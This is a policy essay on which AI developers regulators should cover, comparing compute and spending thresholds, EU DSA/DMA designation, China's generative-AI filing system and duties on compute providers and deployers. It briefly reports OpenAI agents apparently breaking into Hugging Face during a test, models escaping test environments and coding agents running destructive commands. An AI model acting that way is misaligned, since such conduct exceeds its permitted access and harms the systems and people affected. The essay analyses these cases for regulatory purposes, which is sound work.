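Disclosed incidents are weaker evidence about which companies to regulate, because a developer that runs few tests and keeps poor records will have little to disclose. Imagine five large developers that each have two incidents a year, and twenty smaller ones that each have one every two years. Each group has ten incidents a year. If the large developers detect and disclose 80% of theirs and the smaller ones 5%, the public will hear of eight incidents from the first group and, on average, half an incident from the second. Large developers would then account for about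 94% of known incidents but only half of all incidents.

The state reporting laws don't correct for this, because California and New York require incident reports only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Reports from victims are a better check. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. So a victim can report an attack before anyone knows whose model was responsible. If OpenAI had kept no useful records, the attack might never have appeared in a list of AI incidents.

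Selective disclosure probably isn't the whole explanation. Breaking into a well-defended system takes considerable skill, and the leaders' models are likely to acquire it first. The incidents are therefore a good reason to supervise the leaders now, but they don't show that other developers are safe enough to leave alone. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* also lists cases of spies using AI tools and of coding agents running destructive commands on working systems. Such problems can arise far from the developer. None of the incidents it describes caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

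On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed a wider scope, recommending state standards and independent testing for all AI companies. His proposal followed what *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes as "dozens of recent incidents" of models escaping test environments. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes the plan as covering "every major AI company", which could be a much smaller group. The plan is not yet law, and the legislature would have to choose between the two scopes.

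### Lean and state-funded developers

When Bommasani and colleagues call generic thresholds on developers "generally undesirable", they are mainly warning about customary measures such as head count. A test based on AI spending is more specific because it excludes the rest of a large company's business and can cover a start-up before it has customers.

Other proposals already use spending to decide which companies to regulate. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent $100 million or more over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic published a framework in June 2026 that would cover developers of very large models if they earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than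 $1 billion a year on AI research. Those rules would apply to Anthropic itself.

The table shows how these tests apply to K and F from the earlier examples, and to two new hypothetical developers: L, a start-up with no product, and M, a state laboratory that uses government computers for free. It is based on the assumptions that K and F earn all their revenue from AI and that Anthropic's framework would count any training run above 10^26 FLOP as very large.

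| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Annual AI spending | SB 53's heavier duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test | Michigan bill | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $400 million | no | no | yes | no |
| L | 3 × 10^26 | none | $1.5 billion | no | yes | yes | yes |
| M | 2 × 10^26 | none | $300 million | no | no | yes | no |
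| F | 4 × 10^25 | $30 million | $60 million | no | no | no | no |

California's revenue test leaves all four out of the heavier tier, although K, L and M would have the law's lighter duties. The $1 billion spending tests would cover L. Michigan's lower threshold would also cover K and M, but it would bring in more companies that are far from the frontier. A legislature could also cover M with a higher spending threshold by counting the free computing at its market price, provided that it could see M's accounts and had authority over M. Ball's private system would give M less reason to join, because a laboratory that American courts can't reach gains little from protection against American lawsuits.

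No test in the table covers F, which trained its model cheaply on outputs from A's model. Model thresholds have the same weakness. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They would still want special rules for the leading developers, whose models would pose their own risks and be needed for defence. For the remaining developers, they suggest a second set of company-based rules if the dangerous work stays within a manageable number of firms. They doubt that it would for long, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest.

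## Designation of large platforms and gatekeepers in EU law as a model

In California and New York, no official can add a developer to the regulated set by name. Two EU laws give the European Commission this power over large internet companies. The Commission has used the power since April 2023, and several companies have challenged its decisions in court. The Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses harms that spread through online services, such as illegal content, while the Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The EU adopted both laws before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but their procedures could also work for a list of frontier developers.

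### The Digital Services Act

The DSA places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This figure represents 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026). The Commission has to adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more.

Online platforms, except those run by small companies, must publish their average monthly user numbers every six months, even if they are far below the 45 million threshold, so the Commission can see when a service is approaching it. The first figures were due on 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated 19 services on 25 April (European Commission, *Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines*, 2023).

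A designated service has four months to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risks it creates for society, pay for a yearly outside audit and give data to approved researchers. If it stays below 45 million users for a full year, the Commission can end the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

The Commission doesn't have to accept a company's own count of its users. It determined for itself that the pornography site Pornhub had more than 45 million users, and did the same for Stripchat, another such site, in December 2023. Later figures put Stripchat below the threshold, and the Commission ended its designation on 27 May 2025. Stripchat still challenged the original decision, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld it in October 2026, ruling that the Commission could rely on the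 information it had at the time, as PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification* reports.

The European Commission's list of 6 November 2026 contains 25 platforms and three search engines. These 28 services belong to about twenty companies, and five of them belong to Google. The largest is YouTube, with 416.6 million users, while Roblox, a gaming platform, only just qualifies with 46.6 million. Wikipedia is also on the list, because the threshold is based on how many people a service reaches, regardless of how harmful it is.

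### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to *gatekeepers*, companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) sets out the three qualitative requirements that a gatekeeper must meet. The law presumes that a company meets them if it reaches certain numerical thresholds.

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
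|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; the same service in at least three member states |
| It runs a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |
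| Its position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be | Those user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The service must also be a type the law lists, such as a search engine, a social network or an operating system. A company whose figures are high enough has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide whether it is a gatekeeper. When it notifies the Commission, the company can argue that it "exceptionally" isn't a gatekeeper despite its figures.

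The Commission may accept the argument straight away. In September 2023 it did so for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, according to SCL's *European Commission designates six gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act*. It may reject the argument without an investigation if the evidence doesn't "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the evidence does, the Commission can open a market investigation, which should take about five months.

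The Commission can also designate a service whose figures fall below the thresholds, but it must first investigate and show that the service meets the requirements anyway. For example, Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, had too few end users to trigger the presumption. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024, reasoning that its users were locked in and that many businesses depended on it.

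Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud providers in the EU, may be the next to be designated. In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers, although they miss the numerical thresholds (The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026)). It cited their lasting position and the cost of switching to a competitor (tradingcenter.it's *Amazon e Microsoft, Reuters anticipa nuovi vincoli UE per i 2 colossi*). Cloud providers sell mostly to businesses, so the number of individual users is a poor measure of their importance. In early December 2026 the decision was still pending but expected within weeks (TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*).

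As of May 2026, the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* listed seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services between them: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. The Commission had removed Facebook Marketplace's designation in April 2025 because it no longer had 10,000 business users.

### How contested designations were decided

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, brought the first challenge to a gatekeeper designation. It accepted that its figures met the thresholds but argued that the Commission should have given more weight to its reasons for an exception. The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024) summarises the General Court's answers to ByteDance's main arguments.

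ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was low. Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* notes that ByteDance was the only gatekeeper below the €7.5 billion turnover threshold. The court replied that the company's high market value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected its financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users.

ByteDance also argued that many of its users were on other social networks too, and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. The court pointed out that TikTok had reached half their size within a few years and that young people spent more time on it than on other networks. ByteDance further argued that TikTok was only a challenger, whose features Meta and Alphabet had successfully copied. The court answered that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since grown stronger despite the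 copies.

An AI developer that had recently caught up with the leaders could argue, as ByteDance did, that it is a challenger. It would probably struggle in the EU, because Article 52 of the AI Act describes a developer's objection to the systemic-risk category in almost the same words as the DMA. The court did allow companies in ByteDance's position to use non-numerical evidence, provided that it relates directly to the thresholds and isn't a general argument about the law's aims.

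ByteDance has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. On 15 October 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, recommended that it dismiss the case. The judges had not yet ruled. They follow such advice about four times out of five, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

Microsoft and Apple had more success contesting the designation of Bing and iMessage. Both services met the DMA's thresholds, but the companies argued that neither was an important gateway for businesses. After a five-month investigation, the Commission agreed in February 2024 and designated neither. Bing, with 119 million users, is still on the DSA list because reach alone is enough under that law. The two decisions on Bing can both be right, since the DMA deals with market power and the DSA with harm to the public.

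Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and other sellers' goods on the same website. Only the other sellers' part is an online platform under the DSA, so Zalando argued that the Commission should count only the customers who saw those sellers' content. The General Court rejected this argument in September 2025. Zalando could not tell which of its more than 83 million users had seen that content, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. The Commission currently lists 74.5 million users for Zalando's retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, and Zalando is still designated.

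Amazon challenged the threshold itself. It argued that online shops don't create the kind of risk the DSA is meant to reduce, and that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. It accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's business but held that legislators could reasonably regard a marketplace with more than 45 million users as a risk to society, for instance because it could spread illegal products. Legislators who set a simple threshold for AI developers could expect a similar argument from a company that considers its models safe. The Amazon judgment suggests that such a threshold could survive in the EU even if it covered some harmless companies.

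### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot on the Digital Services Act's list. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to 31 March. The extra duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

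It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, partly because the Commission had not published the decision by early November. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some of ChatGPT's users use search. They compare the case to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one of them. The Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems where applicable (Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

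The decision also took much longer than the first ones. The Commission designated the first 19 services about ten weeks after their user figures were due. OpenAI reported about 120 million search users for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold, and the Commission was considering designation by that October, but it took another ten months to decide. It first had to determine what kind of service ChatGPT was, whereas earlier services such as YouTube were clearly online platforms.

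ChatGPT could also become a gatekeeper under the DMA. Generative AI isn't on its list of services, but search engines are, and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched". The presumption of gatekeeper status requires high user numbers in each of three financial years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search only at the end of October 2024, so it could not meet this requirement before the end of 2027. The Commission could act sooner if it opened an investigation.

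The ChatGPT decision is a weaker precedent for frontier regulation than it looks, because the Commission designated the service for its number of users, regardless of which model it ran. A competitor with a more capable model but only 20 million EU users would not be designated.

### What a list of frontier developers could copy

The most useful feature of these laws is that they combine a numerical threshold with judgement. Meeting the threshold creates a presumption that a company is covered, so the regulator can act quickly in ordinary cases and the company has to explain why it is an exception. The Commission designated ByteDance nine weeks after receiving its notification, without opening an investigation. The AI Act already applies a rebuttable presumption to models. A state law could do the same for developers by exempting those above 10^26 FLOP that show their models are well behind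 the best. Fewer developers outside the frontier would then be covered as computing gets cheaper.

Thresholds can also miss services that should be covered, so the Commission has the power to designate services below them. Without this power, it could not have covered iPadOS. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over models, but New York and California would need new legislation to copy it.

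Frontier regulators could also use the reasoning in the Zalando case to deal with developers that avoid testing their models. Zalando had no separate count of the relevant users, and the court allowed the Commission to assume the highest number. A frontier law could likewise let the regulator assume that a distilled model has the dangerous capabilities of the model it learned from, unless the developer can show what the distilled model can do. This would give developers a reason to run the tests.

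The DSA's reporting rule is also easy to copy. Developers will appear in New York's register only after they have become large, whereas online platforms report their user numbers long before they reach 45 million. If every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP had to report its largest run twice a year, a regulator with a threshold of 10^26 would know which companies were likely to cross it next. Some developers might not report, but any company above the lower threshold that failed to do so would clearly be in breach.

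How long each step takes matters more for AI than for online shops.

| Step | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision after a company notifies the Commission (DMA) | 45 working days | ByteDance, 3 July to 5 September 2023 |
| Investigation of a company's objection (DMA) | About five months | Bing and iMessage, September 2023 to February 2024 |
| Investigation of a service below the thresholds (DMA) | Target of 12 months | iPadOS, just under eight months; AWS and Azure, over 12 months and still undecided |
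| Time to comply | Four months (DSA) or six (DMA) | ChatGPT, by January 2027 |
| Removal from the list (DSA) | A full year below 45 million users; duties end four months after the decision | Stripchat's duties ended in September 2025 |
| Judgment of the General Court | Eight months in an expedited case | ByteDance; Stripchat's came almost three years after its designation |

The court cases did not delay the duties. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend the duties while the court considered its challenge, and the court refused in February 2024. A frontier law would also need to keep duties in force during legal challenges, because a three-year suspension could outlast several generations of models.

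Even without a court case, the procedure for services below the thresholds may be too slow. If a regulator began to investigate developer F, which distilled A's model, in January and worked as fast as the Commission did on iPadOS, it would designate F in September. F would then have until the following March to comply, 14 months after the investigation began. By Ball's rule of thumb, reproducing the capability that worried the regulator would by then cost less than a tenth as much. A legislature could shorten the process by applying simple duties, such as reporting incidents, from the day of designation.

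Reviews would also have to be more frequent. The Commission has to check at least every three years whether a gatekeeper still meets the requirements, and every year whether to add new services. Three years is reasonable for a company with an entrenched position, but an AI developer could enter and leave the frontier between two reviews.

### The limits of the analogy

The harms the DSA deals with grow with a platform's audience. If a platform recommends an illegal product to one user in a thousand, a platform with 100 million users reaches 100,000 people and one with 10,000 users reaches ten. An AI model that helps someone build a biological weapon, however, could cause a disaster with a single user, and it may be dangerous before it has any customers. A regulator who counted ChatGPT's users would have learned nothing about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

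A second difference is what someone gains by copying the product. A platform's strength lies largely in its users, and a competitor that copied TikTok's software would not get its 135.9 million EU users. Competitors that imitated TikTok's main features did not stop its growth. But anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model's full capabilities. Designating a platform therefore lets the Commission change how the service works for all its EU users, while designating the developer of an open-weight model does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

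Supporters of designation can reply that the procedure doesn't depend on counting users. The DMA already contains two measures, size and qualitative importance, and a frontier law could replace both with capability. Compute above a threshold would create the presumption, and tests of the model could rebut it or justify designating a developer below the threshold. The regulator could then cover F, which every spending and revenue test in the previous section missed.

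The reply is a good answer to the objection about user numbers. Capability tests are harder to carry out than a count of users, and their results depend on the tools and time that the tester gives the model. But user numbers can also be disputed, as the cases of Pornhub, Stripchat and Zalando showed. The General Court did not require the Commission's figure for Stripchat to be right in hindsight, only that the Commission had used the information available. A regulator could defend a capability assessment in a similar way.

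Getting access to models for testing is a more serious difficulty. Regulators can download an open-weight model or buy access to a commercial one, then test it without the developer's help. To test a model that a company uses only internally, they would need a legal right to do so, and they would first have to know that the model existed.

Capability tests don't solve the problem of copying. If F publishes its weights in January and the regulator designates F in September, the new duties can affect only F's later conduct and later models. After an open-weight release, designation is useful mainly if it applies to the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, because the regulator can then supervise the next model while F is still training it. To prevent the first release, the regulator would have to know about F before F did anything that brought it under the heavier rules. The DSA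 provides this early warning through its reporting duty, and a power to designate developers would need something similar.

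## China's filing system and the case for registering widely

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to file their services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. This applies whatever their training compute or revenue. By 31 October 2026 the CAC had 1,245 services on file, plus 955 products built on them, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). New York's portal, by comparison, takes filings only from large developers.

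### The argument for recording everyone

A threshold based on size works best if the next important developer is already large. DeepSeek was a start-up when it surprised foreign observers in early 2025. The White House and Seoul lists had left out DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, but *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) includes all three in its examples of filed services. *China's AI Landscape* (Qian) analysed more than 6,000 Chinese records and found that most of the country's frontier developers had entered the filing system by late 2024, before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

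Officials who tried to guess which small developers to watch would miss many of the important ones, even if they guessed well. Suppose five of 500 small developers will reach the frontier next year. A regulator picks the 50 most promising, each of which has a one in twenty chance of getting there, five times the average. The regulator should still expect to pick only two or three of the five. If all 500 had to register, the regulator would at least have a name and an address for every one.

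Other industries already register widely for this reason. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) notes that food facilities supplying the American market must register their names, addresses and product categories, and that the EU registers chemicals made or imported in quantities above one tonne a year. Registration also gives courts and regulators someone to contact, because a registered company must typically name an agent who can accept legal papers.

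For AI, however, McKernon and colleagues propose registering only models more capable than those available when they wrote. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4. Both registries would cover few models and place a light burden on developers. China's registry covers many models, but registering requires much more than submitting a form.

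### Algorithm registration and service filing

China has two filing systems with similar names, and many companies have to use both. The older one registers algorithms. It began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. In January 2023 it expanded to "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated text, images, sound and video. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm guide by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), explains that the deep-synthesis rules apply both to companies that offer a service and to those that supply the technology behind it.

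The newer system, for generative AI, has a full filing for models and a lighter registration for products that use them.

| Procedure | What the company submits | How demanding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | The type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment | Largely a formality |
| Generative AI service filing | A model, its training data, test results and safety controls | Officials test the model, often repeatedly |
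| Generative AI product registration | A product that calls a model already on file | Lighter, handled by the local office |

The best account of how officials apply these rules is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other and described procedures that kept changing.

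### How a service gets its number

The legal test is whether a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Officials read this broadly, so it generally covers any chatbot or image generator open to the public, and sometimes products meant only for businesses. A tool that only a company's own employees use is generally exempt. For everyone else, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

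1. The company works out which route applies. If it trained a model, changed a model's weights or runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it needs the full filing. If its product only calls a filed model through an *API*, a connection that lets one program use another, it can usually register with the local office.
2. It normally completes the older algorithm registration first.
3. For the full filing, it assesses the model's safety and sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, with details of the model and the training data. The attachments include a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
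4. It gives officials test accounts. If they don't like the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The national CAC completes the filing and includes the service in its periodic announcements.
6. The company displays the model's name and its filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. A registered product must likewise show which model it uses.

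Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the provincial offices test models themselves, while others said the offices only forward the documents to Beijing. According to Qian, the process usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model.

The display duty reduces the problem of null compliance, which Bommasani and colleagues warned about, where a developer's silence is ambiguous. If a chatbot on sale in China shows no number, any user or competitor has a reason to complain. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a stronger version, in which using an unregistered model would be illegal and customers could ask developers for proof of registration.

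Scholars disagree about whether the Chinese system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, wrote that many companies only register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied, much as they would with a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, because officials can examine a public service before launch and keep it offline. Sabio, whose company sells help with the process, still tells applicants in 2026 to prepare for live testing and several months of review.

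### Growth since 2024

The CAC counts full filings and product registrations separately, and neither series includes the older algorithm registrations.

| End of | Services filed | Products registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 2025 | 346 | not given here |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
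| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The December 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the December 2024 figures are those totals minus the additions made in 2025. The February totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, and the April totals add the 72 filings and 49 registrations that Digital Policy Alert reports for the next two months. The June and August totals come from two Yicai articles that quote the CAC, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

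Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Product registrations grew even faster, from 46 in January and February to 224 in September and October. Most products now joining the system use another developer's model.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the staff time a regulator would need for wide registration. If an official needs an hour to read a one-page form, reading all 2,200 Chinese entries would take 275 eight-hour days, a little more than one person's working year. If a full review takes twenty days, the 497 new filings would need about 45 people for a year, nearly twice the 24 supervisors in the earlier examples. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering using the full procedure only for high-risk models.

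### Services and models that don't appear

The system covers services that the Chinese public can use, because it is meant to monitor AI's influence on public debate and social stability. According to Qian, it leaves out companies' internal use of AI, non-public research (including military work), and overseas operations. A Chinese developer's business abroad therefore raises separate questions for foreign regulators.

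The gap for internal use matters most for frontier safety. A filing duty that begins when a developer offers a public service would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. A laboratory could also train a very capable model and use it for its own research for a year before it had to file.

Updates are nearly as hard to follow. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, although R1 set off a rush of filings by other companies. Sabio writes that providers must reassess a model after a material update and report changes to the information on file. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China lists only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when more than 1,100 services were already on record, many of which had surely received new models or substantial updates by then. Qian concluded from data up to November 2025 that version updates are generally invisible.

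Some services that should be on the list may also be missing. By July 2026, a CAC campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is almost nine times the number of filings and registrations at the end of June. The campaign targeted missing filings, but also other faults such as poor labelling and unsafe training data, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies failed to register. It does suggest that a wide registry needs enforcement staff.

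### Alibaba's 66 entries and DeepSeek's three

Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* reports that in April 2025 Alibaba and its affiliate Ant had 66 entries in the Chinese records and DeepSeek had three. The entries come from a combined set of 3,234 algorithm records and 505 records from the generative AI system, although people often cite them all as algorithm registrations. The counts therefore can't be compared with the CAC's series of filed services.

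An official who ranked companies by their number of entries in the filing system would have put DeepSeek near the bottom, level with Moonshot AI, another highly regarded start-up. NetEase, known mainly for its apps, had 37. Companies with more products and subsidiaries tend to have more entries. DeepSeek had one main product, while Alibaba's entries included a customer-service chatbot for its shopping site, a tool that writes minutes of video calls and an algorithm that generates dance videos.

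Local governments also pay companies to file. Qian found that dozens of cities offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing (about $70,000 to $715,000), and one district of Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) presents the city's 200-odd filed models as an achievement. The payments probably improve compliance, but they make the number of filings a poor measure of how many serious developers China has.

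The records are more useful for narrowing a search. Trivium China estimated that about 2,000 companies accounted for the 3,739 entries, and that about 650 of them supplied tools to other businesses, which is more typical of companies doing advanced work. A regulator could ask those 650 about their largest training runs. It could also count how many registered products are listed as using each model, since a model used in 200 products deserves attention even if its developer has filed only once.

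### Content control

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, information control is a central goal of all three sets of rules behind these systems. The generative AI rules require output to reflect "core socialist values". Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials testing a model care most about the content of its output. Critics of wide registration can therefore argue that China built its system for censorship and that other countries should be wary of copying it.

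Supporters can reply that a government could register developers without judging their models' answers. Neither McKernon and colleagues' proposal nor Hadfield and colleagues' gives officials a reason to judge them. McKernon and colleagues would require no licences or mandatory standards, and their registry would mostly collect information that developers already have. Hadfield and colleagues would keep commercial details confidential.

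But the Chinese system also looked light at first. The 2022 rules gave companies ten working days *after* launch to register an algorithm. The 2023 rules for generative AI refer back to that procedure in almost the same terms, yet officials began testing models before launch and delaying those they disliked. A country that wants its registry to stay light should write the limits into the statute, for example by making a registration valid as soon as the company submits it. Officials could still demand corrections or fine a company for false information, but they could not keep a service offline by not answering its registration.

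### The burden on new companies

A start-up can't easily wait five months for permission to launch, particularly if it has to keep retraining its model during that time. Foreign companies face further obstacles, such as finding a suitable Chinese entity to apply and documenting training data collected abroad. Trivium China found only 13 foreign multinationals in the records, accounting for 0.5% of the entries, which it attributes partly to geopolitical risk. Apple did get its on-device AI service onto the list in July 2026.

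The steady growth in filings shows that many companies can manage the procedure. The CAC publishes only successful filings, however, so they don't show how many companies gave up. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr, which Bit Wise cites, counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had completed the filing. The others hadn't necessarily failed, because research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

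A demanding procedure can also make the registry less complete. Bit Wise expected some companies to concentrate on business customers, or to launch abroad first while they waited for approval. Both choices put models in the parts of the market that the CAC sees least. Companies have much less reason to avoid a one-page form, so a light registry may be more complete as well as cost less.

### What a registry can tell a regulator about safety

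The Chinese filing collects a lot of technical information, most of which the public never sees. Sabio's list covers the model's architecture and computing resources, the sources of its training data, and tests for backdoors and for prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. It has no separate item for the model's ability to hack or to help with biological weapons, the abilities that most concern frontier regulators.

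A one-page form would contain even less. McKernon and colleagues ask for more, including training compute, the source of the training data, security standards and the results of any tests the developer has run. Developers would also confirm or update their entries twice a year, which would help reveal otherwise invisible updates. A wide registry could ask everyone for a few of these facts and request the rest only from developers whose answers stand out.

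Such a registry would find some of the invented developers from the earlier sections and miss others. If F offered its distilled model to the public, it would have to register before launch, and the regulator would learn of the distillation by asking where the training data came from. K would also have to register because it sells access to its model. But a registry of public services would miss L, which has no product, and M, which is a state laboratory, even though each has trained a model with at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator would need a second trigger based on compute or spending to find L, and would also need authority over a state laboratory to find M.

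## The case for duties on deployers, hosts and compute providers

L, the start-up with no product, would not appear in a registry of public services, but it still needs computing power. At the chip speed assumed earlier for K, L's training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 96,000 chips running for 90 days. If L rents them, the company that owns the chips knows L's name, how it pays and how much it uses. A regulator could ask that company for this information instead of waiting for L to report itself.

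The argument for regulating intermediaries starts from developers' dependence on them. A developer often needs a *compute provider*, which rents out computing hardware, and a *host*, which stores a model or runs it for others. The model then reaches the public through *deployers*, the organisations that use it in their products or operations. Even if the number of developers grows, there may still be only a few large compute providers and hosts. Deployers are numerous, but most operate where their customers are, so a national regulator can reach them.

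Suppose there are 200 developers near the frontier instead of ten. The 24 supervisors from the earlier examples could spend a combined 26 or so working days a year on each. If eight companies rented out the chips for nearly all large training runs, the supervisors could spend a combined 660 working days a year on each of those companies.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and help stop illegal payments. The paper adds that far fewer companies can host frontier AI work than can run a bank.

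Opponents of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, supplied an argument for regulating deployers. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations objected to rules on how companies develop models, as opposed to rules on the harms from using them.

### One open-weight model from training to use

N, a hypothetical developer based outside the EU and the United States, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on chips rented from an American cloud company. It publishes the weights on Hugging Face. A second cloud company adds the model to its customer catalogue. A German software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool.

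| Step | Who is involved | What they could check | What they could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cloud company that rents out the chips | N's identity, payments and amount of compute | Further use of its chips |
| Download | Hugging Face | The uploader's account, the files and the documentation; the model's behaviour, if it runs tests | To host the weights |
| Cloud service | The cloud company that runs the model for customers | The model's behaviour before listing it; customers' use, as far as contracts and privacy law allow | To list the model, or to serve a particular customer |
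| Product | The software firm | How well and how fairly the model ranks applicants | To build on this model |
| Use | The supermarket chain | Who gets rejected, and whether staff can explain why | To buy the tool or keep using it |

The cloud company that rents chips to N knows roughly how much compute N has used, but nothing about the applicants the model will rank two years later. The supermarket may notice that the tool rejects too many older applicants, but it cannot find out whether N distilled the model from a competitor's.

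Everyone in the table can refuse something, but only refusing to supply chips might stop N from making the model. Once the weights are public, each company controls only its own copy or service. The blog essay *Responsibility follows control* describes this as a difference between open and closed models. The maker of a closed model typically keeps the weights, decides who gets access and chooses when to update it. With open weights, those decisions can be split among a developer, a repository, a team that modifies the model and a product builder, none of whom controls the others.

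### Deployers

Under the EU AI Act, a *deployer* is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows that the Act covers deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The Act distinguishes a model from a system built with it. In the example, N made the model, but the software firm is the provider of the ranking tool and the supermarket is its deployer.

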